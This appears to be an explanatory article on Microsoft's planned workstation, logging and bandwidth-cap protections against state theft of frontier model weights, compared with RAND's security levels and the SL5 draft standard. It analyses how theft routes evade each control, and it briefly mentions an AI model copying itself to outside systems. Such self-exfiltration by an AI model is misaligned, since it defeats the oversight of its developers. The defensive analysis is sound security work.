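# Tamper-resistant workstations, enhanced logging and bandwidth limits against state theft of frontier model weights

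## What has been proposed, and for which models

Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations, enhanced logging and physical bandwidth limits to secure the most dangerous AI models it may build. These measures are meant to keep anyone from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, out of the network where Microsoft holds them. The proposal is a single sentence that first appeared in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), a short set of rules for assessing and securing the company's advanced models, and it is unchanged in the February 2026 version. Just before that sentence, in both versions, Microsoft concedes that security practices need further work and investment before they can protect such models.

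### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A language model is a long calculation with a fixed structure, called the architecture, and adjustable numbers, called the weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, how wide they are, and how they connect. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts that text, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. During inference, the finished model generates new text from a prompt while the weights stay fixed.

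Training a model is by far a larger single expense than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that Microsoft's framework lists as a security reference, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only for inference. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal.

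*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes pre-training on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 30 trillion tokens of text. The resulting base model has 962 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, they take up about 1.9 terabytes and fit on a consumer solid-state drive.

The architecture is much less worth guarding than the weights. Microsoft AI has published its model's architecture, which has 78 layers, each 6,656 numbers wide, with 512 specialised sub-networks in every second layer, of which 8 work on any one token. Nobody could run the model from that description without its 962 billion weights. Code and training methods would help a competitor train its own model, but it would still need the data and computing power. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the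 developer has little exclusive control over it. RAND points out that weights differ from all of these in two ways that help a defender. They are large, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice or stop, and most people who work with a model never need to read the weights out in full.

A model's outputs constantly leave the developer's network because customers pay for them, but they do not contain the weights. A rival can collect many outputs and train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. However, it has to get those outputs through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and cut off access.

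A developer's control over its model ends once someone else has a copy of the weights. The closest lawful comparison is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and Nvidia's joint paper on such models. The paper said that an organisation holding the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A thief would be in the same position with a model that nobody had decided to release. Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of its owner's systems, cannot be undone for weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

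### The four risk levels

Microsoft's framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. It covers Microsoft's own model development. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. It therefore appears not to cover third-party models that Microsoft only hosts.

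Assessment runs in two steps. Microsoft first tests a model on benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points between pre-training and release. If the model shows frontier capabilities, a deeper assessment follows. Testers then try to draw out the most the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and rate it low, medium, high or critical on each capability that Microsoft tracks. Models with low and medium ratings may go out under the company's ordinary rules, while high and critical ones need further review and mitigations first. The thresholds for the upper two levels are these:

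| Capability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a person of medium skill with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |
| Offensive cyber operations | Meaningful help to an attacker of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Meaningful help to a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel and effective strategies against hardened targets for a well-resourced expert |
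| Advanced autonomy | Tasks worth several days of general human labour, with recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, with a major acceleration of the work |

A critical rating in any one row triggers the top tier of security. The ratings depend heavily on adjectives. For an expert working on a new weapon, the difference between high and critical is whether the threat is "highly dangerous", and Microsoft doesn't say how to measure that. It defends qualitative thresholds by saying that the science of assessing these risks is still young.

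A model's rating before mitigation sets its level of security. This is the right choice for theft because, although training a model to refuse dangerous questions protects the public from misuse by customers, a thief who has the weights can train the refusal away.

For models at the high level, Microsoft commits to protecting against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Required measures include limiting access to the weights of the most capable models to core research and to safety and security teams. They also include encrypting the weights and using several layers of controls in case one fails. Red teams, from outside the company where appropriate, simulate attempts to steal the weights.

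### The sentence on critical risk

Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for critical models, and says these will likely involve tamper-resistant workstations, enhanced logging and bandwidth limits.

It begins with "high-trust developer environments", a phrase that Microsoft does not define. A developer environment is the set of machines and software that researchers use to write, launch and debug code that works with a model. "High-trust" probably means that the company has good reason to believe these machines have not been altered since it set them up. The workstations come after the words "such as", so they are only one example of a high-trust environment. Terminals without local storage, kept in a guarded room, would also satisfy the wording.

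Hardening, in the phrase "hardened tamper-resistant workstations", means removing or locking whatever an attacker could use and the work does not require, such as spare software, open ports and administrator rights. Tamper resistance makes the computer harder to alter, whether by opening the case or by replacing the firmware, the low-level software that starts before the operating system. Microsoft does not specify how long such a machine should withstand an attack, or from whom. Workstations are a good place to begin because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer acts with the engineer's permissions, so the high tier's access rules will not block the intruder.

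Read strictly, "with enhanced logging" applies only to the engineers' workstations. It leaves out the servers that hold the weights and the link to the outside, which would be an odd omission. A log is a record of who did what on a system, and when. Microsoft doesn't say here what baseline "enhanced" refers to, which events to record, how long to keep the record, or who may read or delete it.

The remaining requirement is for physical limits on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, "between devices or networks containing weights and the outside world". An attacker who takes over the software could remove a software limit, but no program can override a limit built into the hardware. The measure works because weights are large. Copying the 1.9 terabytes of the MAI-Thinking-1 base model would take a little over four hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months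 at one megabit per second, which would give the defender much longer to notice. The wording doesn't specify where the limit belongs. A "device" could be a single server, a "network" could be a whole data centre, and "the outside world" could begin at the internet or at Microsoft's own corporate network.

The sentence contains no figures or dates. "Will likely include" does not commit Microsoft to any of the measures, and elsewhere in the framework the company says it will tailor security to each model. The timing is also unclear. Baseline protection applies to any model that enters the first screening, but the stronger measures follow the rating, and a model can't be rated until it exists. A model rated critical may therefore have spent time before its rating on machines that Microsoft secured for a lower tier.

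The most important gap is that Microsoft names the attackers it intends to keep out for high-risk models but names none for critical models. The claim that the measures are for use against states is an inference, and RAND provides the best support for it.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts the protection of weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a particular class of attacker. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied without gaps, and does not cover insiders. An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the most capable states' top-priority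 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was currently impossible to achieve and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

In the 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft cites these levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but it does not say which level goes with which risk rating. The high tier probably corresponds to SL3, because its wording, "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", is very close to RAND's definition of that level. That leaves SL4 or SL5 for critical models, and Microsoft's measures resemble entries in RAND's list for SL4: secure hardware for anyone with access, hardware-level protection of the monitoring logs, and hardware-enforced limits on the rate of output.

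The same source gives reason to believe Microsoft's remark about immature practices. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and they disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful and need not interfere with legitimate use, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Opinions on the upper security levels in general varied even more, from the view that SL3 measures suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

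### Two versions and a pledge to pause

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Microsoft revised much of the text around the sentence. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the three capabilities it already tracked, but set no thresholds for them, so a model cannot yet be rated critical on either. It dropped a trigger based on pre-training compute (10^26 operations) and tied the framework's scope to laws in the European Union, California and New York. It now schedules discussions of how to improve the framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six. It also began using RAND's levels as a benchmark, whereas the first version only listed the RAND report among other references.

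None of this added detail on workstations, logs or bandwidth. The RAND benchmark should not be read as a stricter rule, because Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and are meant to make its practice more transparent.

The February 2026 text still appears to be in force. The transparency report links to it, and *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered that report as news on 7 September 2026. In the same month, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models, designed to work alongside the framework, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft's own schedule requires it to discuss improvements again by February 2027.

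Outsiders cannot easily tell how close any Microsoft model is to the critical level. In the framework, the company commits to publishing each model's risk classification, but the *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), on a model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, contains none. That model is small, with 5 billion of its 137 billion weights active at a time, and may never have reached the deeper assessment.

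Both versions also pledge that if Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. A company report under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme for AI developers, contains the pledge in almost the same words. The pledge somewhat strengthens the loose sentence on critical risk, because Microsoft would have to stop if it had a critical model and no adequate way to secure it. However, Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient. A pause also does not protect weights that already exist, since the files of the unfinished or unreleased model would remain on the company's servers without adequate security.

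## Which attackers the measures have to stop

Microsoft does not say which attackers the workstations, logs and bandwidth limits should stop. Engineers need to know this to decide how long a workstation must resist tampering and how low to set a bandwidth cap. The most usable answer is RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5 and matches each category to one of RAND's security levels.

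### Five classes of operation

Each class of attacker has an upper limit on how many people work on the operation, for how long, with how much money and from what starting position. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged from the 2024 report on weights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
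| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
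| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

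The classes describe operations, so the same agency can run operations of either class, depending on how badly its government wants the model. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most.

The budgets are small for the number of people because a state has already paid for most of its tools. Ten million dollars for 100 specialists over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would do little more than pay their salaries. RAND warns against costing an attack as if the state had to build it from nothing, for example by reasoning that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000. States keep stocks of zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about, and can use the same one in several operations.

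RAND also asked its experts to rate how feasible 38 theft routes were for each class of attacker. Eight routes were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against them. The experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. The ratings may be too low, because many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

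### Why the critical tier points to states

Microsoft names most cybercrime groups and insider threats as the attackers for its high tier, and these fit the description of OC3. Both classes above OC3 consist mainly of state operations, so a critical tier that has to do more than stop OC3 probably has to stop states.

That inference isn't certain, because "most" leaves out the best criminal groups, and Microsoft could have meant the critical tier to deal only with those. A better argument is based on what a critical model can do.

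*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for RAND's top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. A primary use case for the standard is a developer approaching fully automated AI research and development, which is almost the same point as Microsoft's critical threshold for advanced autonomy. The task force expects states to want such a developer's model badly, because it could speed up further AI progress, and to want to keep it from their rivals.

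Its main attacker matches OC5, although it doesn't use that term. OC5 is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion, with access that a state has developed over decades. That access may matter more to Microsoft's plans than the money, because such a state could already have a source on the staff or a hold over a supplier when the company starts to harden its workstations.

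Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and they list other assets to protect besides weights. Research and software could help an adversary build a comparable model, tampered inputs could plant a backdoor, and outputs could help someone imitate the model. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, although it has no measures specific to that case.

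OC4 is therefore the weakest attacker that fits the critical tier, and OC5 is the prudent assumption for a model that can automate AI research. The case for OC5 is weaker if a model is critical only because it helps unskilled people make a known weapon, because the most capable states have little need for that help.

### Anthropic's narrower scope

Anthropic used similar reasoning to exclude targeted state attacks from a security standard. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company secured its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The May 2025 version of the standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources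 that can build new attacks from zero-days. The company expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

Anthropic's standard classifies insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access to systems that process weights rather than by their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access, and this group includes the researchers who work with the weights every day. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. Anthropic did introduce two-party approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth, which would hinder such people, but it did not claim to stop them.

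OC3 explicitly includes a senior member of the research team, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3 on insiders. Microsoft's high tier includes "insider threats", which could follow either the ASL-3 or the SL3 definition.

### What each measure does against each route

Anthropic divides a theft into phases in which an attacker compromises something, such as an employee's laptop or a supplier's software, then gains wider permissions, and finally copies the weights out. Tamper-resistant workstations mostly hinder the initial compromise, a bandwidth cap hinders the copying, and logs can reveal activity in every phase. The ratings in the table are inferences from how the measures work, on the assumption that the logs cover the servers as well as the workstations.

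| Theft route | Tamper-resistant workstations | Enhanced logging | Physical bandwidth cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote intrusion: running malicious code over a network | Slow it if it starts at an engineer's computer; do nothing if it starts at a server | Reveals it, unless the intruder can alter the log | Slows the copying |
| Stolen developer credentials | Prevent their use from other machines, if servers accept only approved workstations | Reveals unusual use, though the intruder looks like the engineer | Slows the copying |
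| Recruited insiders | Slow them by blocking unapproved software and removable drives | Reveals who did what, often only afterwards | Slows copying over the network; does nothing if they carry out a drive |
| Physical entry | Slow tampering with the workstations; do nothing for the servers | Reveals it only if the log also covers doors, cases and drives | Does nothing if the thief takes a drive |
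| Supply-chain implants: hardware or software that someone altered before delivery | Reveal altered firmware, unless the implant is in the part that does the checking | Reveals the implant's traffic on monitored links | Slows the copying, unless the implant is in the limiter or has its own transmitter |
| Side channels: working out secrets from timing, power use or radio emissions | Do nothing without shielding | Does nothing, because listening creates no entry | Does nothing about the leak; slows any later copying of weights |

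These measures rarely prevent theft outright, and they can do so only if the servers refuse every machine that isn't an approved workstation. Mostly they delay theft and warn of it. The bandwidth cap and the logs are therefore both necessary, since slowing the copying doesn't help if nobody notices it, and an alert comes too late if the copying takes minutes.

As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a real campaign usually chains several routes. A measure that does nothing at one step may still help at the next. A side channel, for example, is usually too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but it may leak their decryption key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. The thief still needs the encrypted files, and the bandwidth cap applies if those files leave through the network.

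The bandwidth cap does not apply to weights that someone carries out in a bag. An effective cap makes physical theft more attractive, and an OC4 team includes people who specialise in physical operations. The team may not need to take anything away. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. RAND's general rule is that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Microsoft's three measures therefore also need guards, searches, locked server racks and careful purchasing, none of which appears in its sentence on critical risk.

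Recruitment of insiders is the hardest method to stop because insiders have legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting and monitoring, which they describe as the closest private companies can feasibly come to government clearances. They leave open whether this would be enough against a state, or whether companies would need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

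### Imitating a model from its outputs

An attacker who can learn enough from a model's answers does not need any of these routes. RAND's 38 attacks include two of this kind. Distillation trains an imitation on the answers, and model extraction uses queries chosen so that the answers reveal some or all of the weights.

A bandwidth cap loose enough to allow a useful service cannot prevent distillation. Suppose a rival wants ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 gigabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second link could carry in under four days. The weights of MAI-Thinking-1 would take about six months on the same link. Tamper-resistant workstations do not help, since the rival uses the service as a customer would. Logs help only if they cover customers' queries, which is a separate task from recording what engineers do.

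The Chinese company DeepSeek's own figures from 2025 suggest why imitation is worthwhile. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, but this excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the strong results of V3 and of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. Developers also routinely use distillation on their own models, so its use is not evidence of copying from a rival.

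Defences against model extraction and distillation belong in the public service that answers users' queries. From security level 3 (SL3) upwards, RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, and monitoring queries to block suspicious ones. A rival can spread its queries over many accounts, so the developer also has to recognise accounts that act together. In 2024, most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks, which include extraction and distillation, was very uncertain.

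The surest way to prevent a rival from imitating a model through its outputs is to not offer the model to the public. This is fairly plausible for critical models, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company. The outputs would still accumulate in research files and experiment records, so the task force wants to protect those too. Imitation leaves a rival worse off than stealing the weights would, because the rival has to pay for its own training run and gets only an approximation of the model.

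### Stealing the know-how

A rival can also take the knowledge of how to build such models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may concern the model's architecture, how to clean training data, or how to run a finished model faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was once an unpublished insight.

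Insights are valuable because they substitute for computing power. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately. Someone who had obtained RLHF before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

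A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from stolen insights. A criminal gang probably lacks these and would have to sell the insights to someone better equipped. A state that can mount an OC5 operation can probably find all three domestically. Such a state is the attacker most relevant to the critical tier, and insights may be worth more to it than any single set of weights.

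A bandwidth cap is useless for protecting algorithmic ideas and training code because they are so small. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held with 20 experts said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Large engineering systems are harder to pass on in conversation but easy to send over a network. A training pipeline with 50,000 lines of code at 40 bytes a line would take up two megabytes and cross a one-megabit-per-second link in 16 seconds.

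Workstations and logs do somewhat better, because code and design documents are on researchers' machines. A locked-down workstation makes it harder to copy them in bulk, and a log can show that someone has opened another team's files, but neither affects what a researcher remembers. The workshop participants ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and leaks by former employees. Six of the 44 routes in the resulting catalogue are specific to insights, including drawing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

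The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the lower levels, the developer informally tells only the teams that need to know. At the top level, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected insights happens at approved sites, and the developer restricts travel and may house staff on site. This would probably slow research more than securing the weights does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

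Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Microsoft's measures for critical models would fit that choice. Protecting the weights also protects some insights, since a thief can work out part of a developer's methods from the finished model.

### Can a company stop a top-priority state operation?

The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states have a strong case. A defender has to close every route, including those known only to intelligence agencies, because an attacker needs just one chain of steps that works. RAND assumes that such secret routes exist, and it cites attacks that states had used for years or decades before anyone else discovered the technique. It also lists well-defended victims, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme,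 Google and Microsoft.

Weights are also harder to protect than most secrets because people need to use them. They must be in readable form inside a processor whenever the model runs, and researchers constantly change the code around them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips do not meet SL5 requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host computer's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. New hardware protections take years to develop.

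Another objection is that companies will not adopt measures strong enough to work. Complete isolation and a fully verified supply chain are expensive and slow down research, so a company racing its competitors may install something weaker and call it equivalent, which Microsoft's loose wording would not prevent.

Security can be worth having even if it eventually fails. A state can mount hundreds of OC4 operations but only a handful of OC5 operations, so a theft that requires OC5 uses up one of those few. Every attempt also puts the state's tools at risk, because a defender who discovers a zero-day can report it and spoil it for other operations.

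While AI is improving quickly, delaying a theft is useful even if the theft eventually succeeds. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, has been growing more than tenfold a year. If that continues, a state that gets the weights two years late will have a model built with less than a hundredth of the effective compute that frontier models use by then. A model that matters because it is ahead of rivals would lose much of its value in that time.

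The case for merely delaying theft is much weaker when a model could help someone build a weapon. A model that can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models exist, and a state that steals its weights could lose them to someone less careful. For such a model, delay helps only if the developer or a government uses the time to detect and stop the operation, or to prepare for the leak.

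Nobody has shown publicly that a private company can withstand an OC5 operation, and proof would be hard to get because states have no reason to announce their failures. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues hope that by 2028 or 2029 a developer will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but their standard is still a preliminary draft. A company that starts now can more realistically aim to defeat most OC4 operations and to make an OC5 operation slow and noticeable. It would then have to set a time requirement for each measure, such as how many days a workstation or bandwidth cap must hold out and how soon someone will see the alarm.

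## Deciding where the protected boundary runs

A developer can't specify any of the three measures until it has drawn a boundary around the weights. A bandwidth cap applies to particular cables and limits only what crosses them. A workstation inside the boundary may be able to read the weights directly, while one outside can only send in code and requests, so the two need different designs. The boundary also determines how many people need the strictest vetting and which machines need the fullest logs.

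A tight boundary is easier to defend because it contains fewer machines and people, but more of the laboratory's daily work has to cross it. Thiergart and colleagues specify where the boundary would run in their draft standard for SL5, while Microsoft does not say where its own would be.

### Origin and status of the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It began in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) put its size at around 40 people. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, says the work is urgent because, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

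The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Being listed does not imply that they endorse the contents. The list is provisional and so far includes nobody identified as working for Microsoft.

The document is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them for a particular purpose. For example, one control requires an organisation to isolate components of its choice, and the SL5 overlay specifies the machines that hold the weights. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

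Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The full version is supposed to build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. The task force appears not to have published a later revision, and the draft has no official standing. NIST (2026) is writing its own overlays for AI systems, but these start from the catalogue's moderate baseline, well below what the task force intends.

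### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Thiergart and colleagues draw two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 network, where the developer trains, uses and does research with its most sensitive models. This network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, including city offices, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose it.

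The inner boundary surrounds a weight enclave, which contains the weights and the machines that work on them directly. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A developer may have several, but no network may connect them directly, and bulk transfers between them travel on encrypted drives. The draft also calls the enclaves air-gapped, which is loose wording, because each one needs a narrow link to the surrounding SL5 network. The link carries code and requests in and answers out, and hardware caps the outbound flow. In this design, Microsoft's "outside world" would begin at the edge of the enclave and include the surrounding SL5 network.

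The outer air gap also has an opening, because research needs new data. Everything from outside arrives in a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags. The task force concedes that no existing screening is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

All equipment on the SL5 network is kept in Red Zones, rooms that follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for their own protected facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, sound-insulated barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Extra shielding around the racks in an enclave weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

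These rules apply well beyond the data centre, because any terminal with network access to protected information must also be in a Red Zone. Only people with the highest of the five staff vetting levels may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft describes that vetting level as being for custodians of the weights. If this is read literally, an ordinary researcher would need either a custodian's vetting or a custodian to escort them all day. The next revision will probably have to relax this requirement for rooms that contain only terminals, because a large laboratory could not otherwise staff them.

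The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies the rooms, whereas a government facility would need official approval. The task force itself asks how much assurance this self-certification gives.

### Sorting the laboratory's work

To decide what goes into the enclave, a developer has to ask, for each task, whether a machine must read the weights to perform it. In the table, a covered model is one the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection.

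| Work | Must a machine read the covered model's weights? | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and fine-tuning a covered model | Yes | Enclave |
| Inference | Yes, although the person asking the question need not | Enclave, with prompts and answers crossing the boundary |
| Mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Yes | Enclave |
| Experiments on lower-risk models | No | SL5 network |
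| Writing and debugging code | No | SL5 network |
| Experiments that a covered model designs and codes | No, once it has written the code | Confined machines on the SL5 network |

Most researchers could therefore do most of their work outside the enclave. Someone testing a new training method can try it on a small model first, and someone using the covered model as a coding assistant needs only its answers. Working outside is hardest for interpretability researchers, because they study the weights and the numbers the model computes from them.

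Copies of a model saved late in training are almost as capable as the finished model, so they belong in the enclave too. Fine-tuned and compressed versions do as well. A model that might turn out to be critical should start its training there, before it has a rating.

### Only signed code inside the enclave

Machines in an enclave run only programs on an approved list. Before adding a program to the list, the developer tests it and gives it a cryptographic signature, a short code computed from the program with a secret key. If anyone changes the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the machine won't run the program. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips themselves to check signatures, even those of the small routines that do the arithmetic, so that an intruder who controls the host computer still can't run their own code on the chips.

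The enclave also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types the next. Much exploratory research is done this way, but it would let anyone with access to a session run commands that nobody had reviewed. Instead, a researcher writes a program outside the enclave, tries it on a lower-risk model, submits it for testing and signing, and gets the results back over the narrow link.

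How much this slows research depends on how long approval takes, and the draft sets no target for that. If approval takes a day, a researcher can still submit twenty variations of an experiment together, but can no longer use the result of one to choose the next within the same afternoon. A developer could loosen the rule by signing a measurement tool once and letting researchers change its settings without further approval. The tool would need a short, fixed menu of settings, because a signed program that carries out arbitrary instructions is effectively an interactive coding environment.

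Signing each program separately doesn't prevent someone from copying data out through a sequence of approved operations that are each harmless alone, and current AI chips have no mechanism to stop this. The task force mentions two possible remedies. Firmware on the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. Merging needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write. It is still unknown whether either remedy would work for everyday training and interpretability.

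The rules are looser outside the enclave, where the SL5 network may run code that has not passed full human review, provided it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. This matters for automated research, where a model might write more experiments in a day than people could check.

### Two-party authorisation

A reviewed program can still do harm if one person acting alone can decide when to run it or can hand out the key that decrypts the weights. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve such actions. Under the draft, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest vetting level whenever the action involves weights. A workflow can enforce the rule by waiting for both approvals. Cryptography enforces it more strongly by splitting a key into two parts, each useless alone.

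The task force leaves each developer to decide which actions need two people. A sensible list would include copying weights, releasing their decryption keys, signing code for the enclave and changing the bandwidth cap. The list should be short, because people who approve fifty requests a day stop reading them.

The two-approval rule makes a single recruited employee or one stolen account much less useful to an attacker. It does little if both approvers are working for the attacker, or if the second approver agrees to whatever a trusted colleague asks for. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns against requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response, so an emergency shutdown of the enclave should probably need only one person.

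### What a looser boundary would cost and protect

The obvious alternative is to leave the weights in ordinary cloud clusters and draw the boundary around them. The clusters stay connected to the internet, but outgoing traffic may go only to approved addresses, through a gateway the developer monitors. American agencies recommended this arrangement for training and testing highly capable AI agents in October 2026, in voluntary guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies were mainly concerned with agents that exceed their instructions, but they also advised developers to watch any channel through which someone could copy weights.

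This kind of boundary suits a developer aiming for SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from the same NIST catalogue, and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to twelve months. The gateway is a weak point against a state because an intruder might take over the software it depends on, and an approved address can receive stolen data as easily as legitimate traffic.

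As a middle course, the developer can build an enclave but leave the rest of the company online. The assessments in this table are inferences from how the three designs work.

| Boundary | Protects | Leaves exposed | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cloud clusters behind a monitored gateway | Weights, from most criminals | Weights, if a state controls the gateway or staff at the data centre | Little disruption to research |
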